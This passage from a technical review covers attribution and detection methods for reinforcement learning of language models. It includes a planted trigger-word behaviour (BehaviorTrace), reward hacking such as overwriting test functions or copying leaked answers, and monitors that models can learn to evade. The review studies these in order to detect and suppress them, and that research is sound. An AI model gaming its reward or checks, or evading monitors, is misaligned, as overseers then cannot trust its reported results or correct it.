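The method can miss hacks that develop during training. If the starting model failed or succeeded on every attempt at a prompt, all the stored advantages are zero and the prompt has no gradient. This excluded more than half of the 47,000 prompts, which could easily include some on which the model later discovered an exploit. If the starting model sometimes solved the problem honestly, the prompt gets a score, but it reflects the honest solutions. To trace the hack, the developer would need rollouts from the period when the model began to use it.

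### What a training speed-up can establish

These methods were built to make training faster, and several do, but a score can speed up training without identifying what caused a behaviour. For example, averaging noisy gradients works better if the outliers are removed, so keeping the rollouts that agree with the batch could speed up training even if the discarded ones had done little harm.

Zhu and colleagues compared their estimated gradients with gradients from fresh rollouts on 50 problems. The two usually pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 for 40 of the 50. But when they ranked the problems by similarity to one another, the top 10% agreed only 28.8% of the time. That was still good enough to speed up training, but a developer couldn't rely on it to find the few prompts behind a hack. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of a gradient, so it can't estimate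 how much a prompt changed the model.

CROPI did better than random selection, which shows that the choice of prompts mattered. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 70.3% with CROPI, 69.4% with the full dataset and 68.0% with a random 10% redrawn in each phase. However, selecting prompts by influence once, at the start, gave 68.7%, below the 69.3% from selecting once by pass rate (how often the model solves the problem). Much of CROPI's advantage may therefore come from updating the selection. A pass-rate selection updated on the same schedule would have been a useful comparison.

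Hu and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They removed the records with negative scores from a single round, retrained from the start of that round and measured the change in reward. Reward usually rose, while removing random records usually lowered it. This is good evidence that the negative records, as a group, reduced the reward gained from that round's update. The test didn't isolate the effect of any one record, and it measured reward rather than a specific behaviour. The scores were also less reliable in rounds where standard PPO made the policy worse. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because the later data depend on the model.

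The same comparison with random removal could test a causal claim about one behaviour if the target were specific to that behaviour. It would need several training runs, because the random seed and the rollouts the model generates can each change the ranking. In October 2026, Nautiyal knew of no earlier evaluation of attribution in reinforcement learning that reported how much its results varied with both the seed and the rollouts.

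## Do influence scores find the rollouts that taught a behaviour?

To test whether influence scores find the right rollouts, a researcher has to know in advance which rollouts those are. Nautiyal, an independent researcher, therefore planted a behaviour during GRPO training and released the experiment as BehaviorTrace, an open toolkit for evaluating attribution methods. The influence scores found the rewarded rollouts at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking rollouts by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well.

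### Planting a nonsense word

The planted behaviour is to write the nonsense word "QZXBT" when the prompt contains the nonsense word "frobnitz". The model is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and training has two stages:

1. **Supervised warm-up.** The model trains for 200 steps on ten examples that pair frobnitz with QZXBT, so that it writes the word often enough for reinforcement learning to reward it.
2. **GRPO.** The model trains for 1,000 steps with 16 rollouts per step, in groups of four. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts are eligible for a bonus reward of 8, which they get if they contain QZXBT.

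Nautiyal then gave the model 20 new prompts that contained frobnitz but no instruction to write QZXBT. Three training runs that differed only in random seed produced QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of these prompts. In each run, about 1,400 to 1,500 of the 16,000 rollouts had received the bonus, and an attribution method should find these rollouts.

The evidence that such rollouts cause the behaviour comes from earlier runs with a closely matched setup, in which the bonus was available throughout training. Across three seeds, retraining without the rewarded rollouts reduced the number of test prompts on which the model wrote the word by seven, three and six out of 20. Removing an equal number of other rollouts at random did not change this number on any seed. On the first seed, the model still wrote the word on 13 of the 20 prompts without the rewarded rollouts, so the warm-up had probably taught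 it much of the behaviour.

These runs predate Nautiyal's checks that each run starts fresh and has the right number of rollouts. The checks later caught a run that had silently resumed from an interrupted one and mixed data from both.

### Finding the right steps but not the right rollouts

Nautiyal compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, using all of the model's parameters. An earlier version used only the first 65,536 parameters, which cover the embeddings of about 43 tokens. The trigger wasn't among those tokens, so that version's scores were meaningless.

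The main targeted method ranks rollouts by the cosine similarity between their gradient and the gradient of producing the planted word. It is essentially GAS, a version of TracIn that Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) developed to detect poisoned training data in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They noticed that a model can learn a group of similar malicious examples so well that each one ends up with a low loss and a small gradient, so a plain dot product gives them all low scores. Dividing every gradient by its length stops small gradients from lowering the scores.

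The table gives the precision on the three seeds. If a run has 1,500 rewarded rollouts, precision is the share of the 1,500 top-ranked rollouts that got the bonus. The trained window is the early steps with a nonzero gradient.

| Ranking | Whole run | Trained window |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity (GAS) | 0.404, 0.383, 0.421 | 0.473, 0.451, 0.460 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399, 0.384, 0.415 | 0.482, 0.458, 0.441 |
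| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.402, 0.392, 0.413 | 0.472, 0.452, 0.452 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422, 0.396, 0.385 | 0.466, 0.465, 0.450 |
| Chance | 0.094, 0.094, 0.086 | 0.472, 0.468, 0.432 |

Over the whole run, gradient size beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. In the trained window, every method was within about 0.03 of chance.

GRPO's normalisation explains this pattern. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and a larger bonus doesn't produce a larger update. Groups with equal rewards produce no gradient (this setup has no KL penalty), so the size of a step's gradient depends largely on how many of its groups had unequal rewards. A random bonus makes rewards unequal. If all four rollouts contain QZXBT and nothing else affects their rewards, there is a 7 in 8 chance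 that some get the bonus and others don't. This source of variation disappears once the bonus ends. A method can therefore score well just by finding the steps in which the model was learning something.

The experiment also gave all 16 rollouts in a step the same gradient, so no method could tell them apart. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have scored only 0.55 to 0.58. Nautiyal presents this as a flaw of recording one gradient per step, not as a finding about influence scores. A version of Hu and colleagues' local method scored zero for a similarly artificial reason. It covered only a window of late rollouts, after the bonus had ended.

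Receiving the bonus also seems to be a poor measure of how much a rollout taught the model, though this is an inference from the published figures. Only half of the early rollouts were eligible for the bonus, yet 43% to 47% received it, so about 86% to 94% must have contained the word. If rollouts were independent, between 56% and 79% of the early groups would have contained the word in all four rollouts. When two rollouts in such a group get the bonus, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the pushes towards and away from the word roughly cancel. Many of the rollouts treated as correct answers may therefore have taught the model very little, and a good influence score should rank those low.

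### Comparing rollouts within a group

To separate individual rollouts, Nautiyal computed a gradient for each one. The training logs contained only hashes of the text, so Nautiyal generated new rollouts from a checkpoint at step 100. The new test measures whether a method ranks a rollout that contains QZXBT above one from the same group that doesn't, whereas the earlier question was which rollouts had received the bonus. A text search could do this ranking perfectly, so the test shows whether the gradients carry information about the behaviour, but not which rollouts taught it.

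Fluency, measured as the average log-probability of a response's tokens, did at least as well as every gradient method compared on the same rollouts. For the third seed, its AUC was 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for the main cosine method. By step 100, 82% to 93% of the responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it had a low probability under the model. Any score that tracks how typical a response is will therefore appear to detect the behaviour.

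Nautiyal removed the part of each score that fluency could predict within a group. The target was now the difference between the gradients of two sentences, identical except that one contained QZXBT and the other an ordinary word. The AUCs below include 95% confidence intervals.

| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction (cosine) | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
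| Gradient size | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Nautiyal specified before the experiment that direction should clearly beat both chance and gradient size, but it didn't on any seed. Seed 1 came closest, though its confidence interval was slightly wider than the preset limit. When Nautiyal generated new rollouts from the same checkpoint, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is no longer distinguishable from chance.

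The two measurements in this reversal differ by only about 1.8 standard errors if the second was as noisy as the first, so both are compatible with one weak effect. Still, a researcher would have reported a success after running only the first test and a failure after running only the second. Nautiyal concludes that no attribution result from a single run of reinforcement learning is reliable, including any one of these.

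### The signal in the tokens

One result did hold on all three seeds. When Nautiyal computed the gradient of only the QZXBT tokens, it had cosine similarities of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 with a target built from the same word in the model's own responses. We would expect unrelated gradients compressed to 65,536 numbers to have similarities within about 0.01 of zero.

The target had to come from the right context. When Nautiyal instead placed QZXBT at the start of a reply, the similarities were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. A developer tracing a hack should therefore build the target from hacks the model wrote rather than from an invented example. The method Quirke and colleagues describe already does this, using a language model to grade sampled responses.

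The few tokens that carry the behaviour make up only a small part of a whole response's gradient, which may be why the direction was so hard to detect there. Scoring tokens or short passages could work better. But two gradients for producing the same word should be somewhat similar, especially as this model uses the same embeddings for input and output. The result shows that the target measures the right thing, but it doesn't identify any rollout that taught the word. It also may not carry over to a behaviour like sycophancy, which is spread over a whole response.

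### A checklist for attribution in reinforcement learning

Nautiyal turns these problems into six requirements for future evaluations:

- Compare the method with a ranking by gradient size that uses no target.
- Before setting a threshold for success, work out the best score the test allows and the score expected by chance.
- Check that the compressed gradient covers the parameters and tokens involved in the behaviour.
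- Build the target from places where the behaviour really occurs.
- Include fluency as a baseline and control for it.
- Use several training seeds and several sets of generated rollouts.

The checklist rests on narrow evidence from one author, one model of 1.5 billion parameters, one reinforcement-learning algorithm and one planted word. All the tests of individual rollouts used a single point in training, and the cosine method was the only established estimator tested with the fluency controls. Nautiyal also didn't test the scores directly by retraining the model without the rollouts they ranked highest. The results show that an evaluation can easily go wrong, but not that attribution in reinforcement learning is impossible. However, a planted word is an easy test in one respect, because searching for the word and checking which rollouts had high advantages would find nearly all of the right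 rollouts.

### Errors in the scores themselves

Size and fluency can make a poor score look good, and a score can also be inaccurate. Deng and colleagues sort the causes of inaccuracy into three levels. Configuration errors occur when the formula doesn't match how the model was trained, for example because it assumes a different optimiser. Algorithmic errors come from approximations, mainly treating the effect of a small change as linear. System errors, such as rounding, affect even direct retraining and turned out to be relatively small.

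The researchers address the optimiser error with a score called AdamW-influence. Under plain gradient descent, removing an example changes only the parameters, but under AdamW it also changes the optimiser's running averages of past gradients and of their squares. AdamW-influence tracks all three changes through the remaining training steps, which takes about three times the memory and compute per step. For language models, the researchers track only a random subset of the parameters at a time and average the results over ten subsets, because the usual compression would mix parameters that AdamW scales separately.

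The remedy helps but leaves a large error. On Llama 3.2-1B with a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, it raised the rank correlation between scores and measured effects from 0.156 to 0.276. That run had only 64 training steps (512 examples in batches of eight). BehaviorTrace used a similar learning rate and a slightly larger model but trained for 1,000 steps, and the error in a rollout's score grows with the number of steps remaining after it. So we should probably not expect accurate scores for rollouts from early in such a run, even with a perfect evaluation.

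Deng and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with the remaining error. The first is to estimate the error in each example's score, which requires no retraining. On small image classifiers, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error. The second is to measure each example's influence over fewer subsequent training steps. In their experiments on choosing training data, the best horizon for a digit classifier rose from 5 to 25 steps as the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. This supports scoring rollouts over short periods, as many methods for language models do, if the goal is to measure their immediate effect.

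None of these experiments involved reinforcement learning. They also measured effects with the later training data held fixed, so modelling AdamW more accurately wouldn't capture how a rollout changes what the model generates next. RL-IF can include that effect, but its LDS on simulated robots was only about 0.2.

### Agreement between methods

A developer who doesn't know which rollouts taught a behaviour might run several attribution methods and trust the rollouts they agree on. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied how often methods agree. They fine-tuned seven base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and compared 12 methods on 1,000 training documents for each combination of model and dataset. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text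 embeddings from separate models, and word overlap.

Methods from the same family represented documents similarly, but methods from different families agreed little. A second test measured how accurately one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 0.65 only when word overlap was paired with text embeddings. These patterns changed little from one base model to another.

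Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more even if their full rankings differ, which would explain why different methods often do equally well in practice. Their pairwise test doesn't quite show this, because it fits a separate coefficient for each test response and the coefficient can be negative. Two methods that rank documents in exactly opposite orders therefore count as predicting each other perfectly. This probably explains why gradient similarity and influence functions predicted each other well even though their rankings had almost no correlation on average. If the rankings match for some test responses and are reversed for others, the average correlation is close to zero while the prediction accuracy stays high. The difference matters to a developer who wants to remove the most harmful rollouts, because they need to know which end of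 the ranking those rollouts are on.

The study didn't retrain any models without the top-ranked documents, so it doesn't show which family of methods is right. It does suggest that agreement within a family is weak confirmation. The three targeted methods in BehaviorTrace had nearly identical precision, but they all use the same gradients and so share the same confounds.

### When the cause doesn't look like the effect

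The rollouts that taught QZXBT are easy to find because they contain the word. *Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Emergent Misalignment from Harmless Rewards* (Jørgenvåg, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) may describe a case where the rollouts that taught the behaviour look harmless. According to Nautiyal, the paper shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more broadly misaligned even when the reward is harmless, and that GRPO needed a supervised warm-up of roughly 100 examples to learn the behaviour. A monitor that searched the rollouts for misaligned text might then find nothing that explains the change.

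Supervised experiments suggest that resemblance is a poor guide in such cases. One dataset used by Kowal and colleagues contains mathematics solutions with logical mistakes, and training on it can make a model's answers to unrelated questions more "evil". Comparing the training examples' activations with a direction for "evil" sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples, although the same method worked well on bad medical advice. Gradient-based scores were more reliable on the mathematics data.

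The wording of the target can also skew gradients. In another of their examples, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Influence functions traced this answer mainly to training examples about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers instead used the concept "evil" as the target, the top topics included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

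The opposite mistake is to blame data that resemble the behaviour but don't cause it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment. They found many texts about villains, manipulation and domination, paired them with suitable prompts, and fine-tuned three models on them. But the highest rate of misaligned answers in any run was only 4.6%, and a third of the answers in that run were incoherent.

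Vetter and colleagues then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training Gemma 3 27B on these raised the misalignment rate to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. The content therefore mattered, but only in a suitable form, and they do not establish whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made it suitable.

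An experiment with a harmless reward could test attribution on a harder case than QZXBT. A researcher could give the reward only on certain prompts, measure how misaligned the model becomes, and then retrain it without the top-ranked rollouts. Separate control runs would remove the same number of rollouts, chosen by gradient size, by fluency or at random. This proposal is untested, and the researcher would also have to score the warm-up examples, since they may account for much of the behaviour.

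The behaviour may also come from many rollouts rather than a small set. If one reward rule applies to every rollout, its effect may be as diffuse as the sycophancy in OLMo 3. The developer would then learn more from training once with a different reward than from ranking the rollouts.

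## Can gradients tell a hacked solution from an honest one?

A developer has to find a hack before tracing it to the training data that caused it. A text search can find a planted nonsense word, but it can miss a leaked answer that the model copies and presents with reasoning that looks honest. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to detect such hacks. Its method, Gradient Fingerprint (GRIFT), separated hacked responses from honest ones better than two methods that don't use gradients, until nearly all the responses were hacks. GRIFT classifies responses but doesn't identify the training data behind them.

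### From a response to a fingerprint

GRIFT takes a set of prompts and responses from one checkpoint and processes them in five steps:

1. **Choose five layers.** Compare each layer's activations on the responses with those of the layer before it, and choose the five layers that change the activations most.
2. **Take the gradient.** Freeze the model and attach adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to the attention matrices in those layers. Compute the gradient of the response's negative log-likelihood, given the prompt, for the adapter weights only.
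3. **Project and normalise.** Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the fingerprint.
4. **Form two clusters.** Run k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each fingerprint to the nearer one.
5. **Label the clusters.** Inspect the 16 responses closest to each centre. The cluster with the larger share of honest examples becomes the honest cluster and the other becomes the hack cluster.

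In the experiments, GPT-5.3 inspected the examples in place of a human expert, without being told what the loophole was.

The score of a response depends on its squared distances to the two centres, d(hack) and d(honest):

S = exp(−d(hack)) / (exp(−d(hack)) + exp(−d(honest)))

The paper's introduction describes this score as higher for honest responses, but the formula in its methods section, given here, makes it higher for hacks. Below, a high score means a likely hack. A response with d(hack) = 0.5 and d(honest) = 0.9 scores about 0.60, and a response equally far from both centres scores 0.5.

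Expanding the squares shows that the score depends on the fingerprint only through its dot product with the direction from the honest centre to the hack centre. The score does not use rewards or advantages.

### Three tests

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested GRIFT on checkpoints from three RLVR runs, each with a different loophole:

- **Mathematics with a leaked answer.** Each prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number.
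- **Code with a leaked solution.** Each prompt contained a hint that gave away the solution to a programming problem.
- **Logic by guessing.** The prompts were multiple-choice questions from AR-LSAT, a dataset of analytical reasoning problems. Nothing was leaked, but a model could pick the right option without sound reasoning.

For mathematics and code, the true labels came from a counterfactual test used in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one, then labelled the model's response honest if it still answered correctly and a hack if it now failed. For logic, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound, so a "hack" there means a right answer with flawed reasoning, which could include honest mistakes as well as guesses.

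One of the two competing methods was TRACE, also from Wang, Joshi and colleagues. It cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, forces an answer at each and measures how early the model can earn the reward. A model that copies a leaked answer can usually earn the reward almost immediately. The other method was a monitor, a language model that reads the response and classifies it as a hack or not.

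The table gives approximate F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged responses that are correctly flagged) and recall (the share of target responses that the method flags).

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Code | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Mathematics, early in training | 77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |

On mathematics, GRIFT's score fell to 67% at training step 15 and 16% at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks. K-means tends to form clusters of similar size, so when nearly every response is a hack, many hacks end up in the honest cluster. Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that early detection matters more, because a developer can still intervene. But a developer who doesn't know what share of responses are hacks can't tell when GRIFT has stopped working. TRACE may be the better choice late in training. In its creators' tests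 on mathematics with leaked answers, it reached an F1 of nearly 100% on a model that had learned to hack.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which class F1 treats as positive. Hacks made up about 80% of responses late in the logic and code runs, so if hacks are the positive class, flagging every response at that stage would score nearly 90%, which is better than GRIFT. If honest responses are the positive class, calling every response honest would score only about 33%. The collapse on mathematics suggests that honest responses are the positive class, at least for that task, because if hacks were, flagging a random half of the responses at step 20 would have scored about 65%.

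The comparison with the monitor also gives GRIFT an advantage. The monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion parameters (32 billion for code), while GRIFT used labels from the much stronger GPT-5.3, though only for 32 examples per checkpoint. Even GPT-5.3 labelled too many code examples honest. It judged 94% to 100% of the inspected examples in the honest cluster to be honest, but only 55% to 59% of the cluster passed the counterfactual test, compared with 9% to 10% of the hack cluster. The labels still correctly identified which cluster was more honest, and GRIFT requires nothing more from them.

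### What the clusters might reflect

Gradient size cannot explain these results, as it did much of the apparent success in BehaviorTrace, because every fingerprint is scaled to the same length. Hacked and honest responses were also similar in length. The gradients contained information not readily available from the model's activations. At step 5 on mathematics, clustering activations from the same layers gave an F1 of 65%, and clustering text embeddings gave 58%.

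A linear classifier trained on labelled activations scored only 49%. This is surprising, because other researchers have detected test overwriting with a similar classifier. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about activations in general.

Problem difficulty is another possible confound. Under the counterfactual test, a response is honest if the model could solve the problem without the correct hint, so easy problems will mostly have honest responses and hard problems will mostly have hacks. The clusters could therefore partly reflect difficulty. A researcher could check this by comparing hacked and honest responses to the same problem, as Nautiyal did within GRPO groups. The paper also doesn't control for fluency, which did as well as gradients in Nautiyal's comparison.

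### Fine-tuning on the responses that pass

Wang, Pham and colleagues also used GRIFT to repair models that had begun to hack. They stopped RLVR before hacking took over, sampled responses to all the training prompts and kept those with correct answers. They then removed the likely hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table's results for mathematics and code count only answers that pass the counterfactual test. Its results for logic are ordinary test accuracy, so they include lucky guesses.

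| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| RLVR with the loophole, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

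Filtering with GRIFT gave the best result on every task, but on mathematics it closed only about a third of the gap between the checkpoint and loophole-free training, and on code only about a fifth. On code, fine-tuning on randomly selected responses made the model worse, probably because many of them were hacks.

GRIFT's lead over TRACE is small, at about nine of the 440 test problems in mathematics and seven of the 230 in logic, and the paper gives only one result per method, without repeated runs. The selected mathematics responses provide more direct evidence, since 88% of those selected with GRIFT passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% of those selected with TRACE.

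### From a detected hack to an attribution target

GRIFT uses gradients but does not identify which training examples caused a hack. Each fingerprint describes how training on a response would change the current model, and clustering compares these fingerprints with one another. An attribution method would instead compare the gradient of a detected hack with the gradients of rollouts the model trained on earlier.

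Detection could supply the target for that comparison. The procedure would be:

1. Use GRIFT to find likely hacks and confirm them with a counterfactual test. At step 5 on mathematics, 36% of the responses in the hack cluster were honest.
2. Match each confirmed hack with an honest response to the same prompt. The target is the log-probability of the hack minus that of the honest response, averaged over the pairs. Subtracting removes much of what the two have in common, such as the topic and the format.
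3. Score the rollouts from the rounds of training in which the target rose.
4. Check the ranking by retraining, with removal at random and by gradient size as controls.

This procedure is untested. Ranking rollouts by GRIFT score would be simpler, but it would find rollouts that resemble hacks, whether or not the model learned anything from them.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show what a target of this kind can reveal in a case small enough to compute exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the log-probability of a hacked answer h to a problem x changes at the rate

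(1/N) Σ E[A(x′, y′) · ∇log π(h|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′)], summed over all N problems x′

Here E is the average over the answers y′ that the model gives to x′, and A is an answer's reward minus the model's average reward on x′. Each term in the sum is one problem's influence on the hack. The formula was already known. A problem generally makes the hack more likely if its checker accepts the same wrong answer, and less likely if its checker rejects it, because the wrong answer then earns less than the model's average reward on that problem.

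Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of rewarded answers were hacks. Reinforcement learning reduced that share to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but raised it to an average of 16.0% when all 64 problems accepted the same one. The ten runs in the shared case ranged from 2% to 56%. The checker made the same number of errors in both cases. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

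This means that rewards for some problems can cause a hack on another. It also means that some rollouts make a hack less likely, so removing them could make it more common.

### Penalising or discarding flagged rollouts

A developer who can detect hacks during training can act on them immediately, without tracing them to training data. *Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compares two ways of doing so. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, in an environment where the model could overwrite the function that tested its code. Before training, the model did or attempted this in 0.09% of responses. In every run without an intervention, the model discovered the hack within about 100 training steps, and the resulting models hacked 79% of the time.

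The two interventions both rely on a monitor that flags hacks:

- **Penalty.** Subtract an amount equal to the reward for a correct solution from the reward of each flagged rollout.
- **Screening.** Discard flagged rollouts before computing advantages, so that they contribute nothing to the update.

Screening and the penalty closely match the two counterfactuals for a rewarded hack. Screening deletes the rollout, while the penalty corrects its reward and so can also push the model away from hacking.

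With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. In both cases, the models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Under screening, hacking rose gradually during training even though no hack contributed to any update, probably because some rollouts overwrote the test function but also solved the problem. The monitor didn't count these as hacks, so they still earned a reward, and the behaviour spread. A developer tracing the cause of the later hacks would have to search among correct solutions.

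The researchers also tested imperfect monitors. For two of them, they flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels at random, which lowered its accuracy to 90% and 70%. The others were a probe on the model's activations and a language-model judge. With three runs for each combination of monitor and intervention, they found:

- **Less accurate monitors hurt coding performance.** The correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. At equal accuracy, models trained with screening performed 2.3 percentage points better.
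- **Accuracy did not predict hacking.** The judge was right only about half of the time during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks. It still gave some protection as a penalty, while two of the three runs that used it for screening learned to hack.
- **The kind of error may matter more than the number.** Penalties from the probe, which was 80% accurate, prevented hacking in all three runs. With random errors and 90% accuracy, one run in three learned to hack.

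Most runs either suppressed hacking completely or ended with hack rates of 40% to 60%, so a single run of screening or penalties is weak evidence of how well the method works. The rate exceeded 20% in four of 15 screening runs and one of 15 penalty runs. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it is only suggestive evidence that penalties suppress hacking better.

The failed penalty run shows why the size of the penalty matters. A correct solution earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for correct formatting. A hack earned 0.5 if penalised and 3.5 if missed. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns 0.8 on average, which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. False alarms widen this gap by penalising honest failures too. For hacking to earn less than failing honestly, the penalty has to exceed the 3-point reward for a correct solution divided by the difference between the monitor's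 catch rate and its false-alarm rate. With rates of 90% and 10%, the penalty has to be more than 3.75 points. This calculation uses only average rewards and ignores how GRPO normalises them within groups.

Screening failed for a different reason. When the monitor flagged too many rollouts, few remained in each batch, so any hacks it missed had a large effect on the update.

Two conference papers from 2026 extend this work with the same model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds a medical chat environment that partly rewards sycophancy, and its best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that better monitor designs cut hack rates from 70–100% to 0% in medical chat and biography writing. It also finds that training against even a highly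 accurate monitor can teach a model to evade it, so a low rate of flagged rollouts is not enough to show that hacking has stopped.

### Changing the training signal without labels

Some methods don't need a monitor to label each rollout as a hack or not. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) uses a "shortcut" direction in the model's activations, derived from pairs of ordinary sentences unrelated to code. The more strongly a rollout activates this direction compared with others in its group, the more the method reduces its reward before GRPO computes the advantages. In an environment where Phi-4-mini could rewrite its tests, this lowered the hack rate after training from 99.9% to 24.9%. Wu and Tang call the change a discount, but at the strength they chose, it makes the reward negative for any rollout that activates the direction more than average, so it works more like a penalty and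 can also punish honest solutions.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) penalises large policy gradients during training rather than scoring individual rollouts. The paper argues that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the response changes the reward a lot, and that the penalty steers training towards flatter regions. When a language model judged answers to school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a true accuracy of 67.8%, compared with 55.5% for a model trained with the usual KL penalty.

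Their theoretical argument assumes continuous actions rather than text, and they acknowledge that the method could favour a hack in a flat region. Including a certain keyword might be such a hack if the checker accepts any program that contains it, because the model could change almost everything else in the program without losing the reward.

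## How can influence be divided among the steps of a computation?

Most influence scores give a training example a single number for each target, which doesn't show which stage of the model's computation the example affected. For looped transformers, Kaissis and colleagues split the TracIn score into one part per loop step, and the parts add up exactly to the original score. The algebra is sound, but their experiments are weaker evidence about where a model does its reasoning than the paper suggests.

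### How a looped transformer works

An ordinary transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A looped transformer has three parts, which Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, call the prelude, the recurrent block and the coda. The prelude turns each token into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. The recurrent block updates these states and then takes its own output as its next input, as many times as the developer chooses. The coda turns the final states into predictions. Writing h₀ for the prelude's output, w for the weights of the recurrent block and τ for the number of loop steps,

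hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, e; w), for t = 1 to τ

Here e is a copy of the prelude's output, which many models feed into every loop step so that the original input stays available.

One model that Kaissis and colleagues studied has two layers in the prelude, four in the recurrent block and two in the coda. With four loop steps it is as deep as a 20-layer network, and with 16 it is as deep as a 68-layer one, but it has 328 million weights in both cases. Developers can therefore use more computation on a hard problem without adding weights or making the model write more text. However, the extra computation takes place in hidden states, which people can't read as they can a written chain of reasoning.

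### Why the gradient is a sum over loop steps

Imagine that each loop step had its own copy of the weights. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards from the loss, would then give a separate gradient for each copy. In a looped transformer all the copies are the same weights, so a change to w changes every loop step at once, and the gradient is the sum

∇ℓ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_τ

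where φₜ is the gradient for the copy used in loop step t. It is the product of two factors. One is how the loss depends on the state hₜ, including everything that later loop steps do with that state. The other is how hₜ depends on w if hₜ₋₁ stays fixed.

Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1, and each loop step computes hₜ = w·hₜ₋₁ + 1 with w = 0.5. Three steps give 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The derivative of the final state with respect to w is 2.75, the sum of 0.25 from step 1, 0.75 from step 2 and 1.75 from step 3. The last step contributes the most, mainly because each later step halves the effect of any earlier change.

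### From one score to a score per loop step

Where TracIn uses the whole test gradient at each checkpoint, Step-Decomposed Influence (SDI) uses only the part that comes from one loop step:

Iₜ(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(wₖ, z) · φₜ(wₖ, z′)

The proof that these scores add up to TracIn takes one line. The φₜ add up to the test gradient, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

Σₜ Iₜ(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(wₖ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₖ, z′) = TracIn(z, z′)

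This total covers only the weights of the recurrent block. It leaves out any influence through the prelude and the coda.

Suppose there is one checkpoint, the learning rate is 0.1 and the training gradient is (1, 2). If the test gradient has the parts (2, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1), the SDI scores are 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2, and the TracIn score is 0. The TracIn score is correct to a first approximation, because one update changes the weights for all three loop steps and the effects on the test loss cancel. Kaissis and colleagues give this kind of cancellation as a reason to split the score. The score of 0.4 is the predicted fall in the loss if only loop step 1 used the updated weights. A researcher could check this prediction without full retraining by using the updated weights in one loop step and the old weights in the others. Kaissis and colleagues don't report such a check.

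These scores estimate how training on an example as a whole affects each loop step of the computation on the test example. There are two variants:

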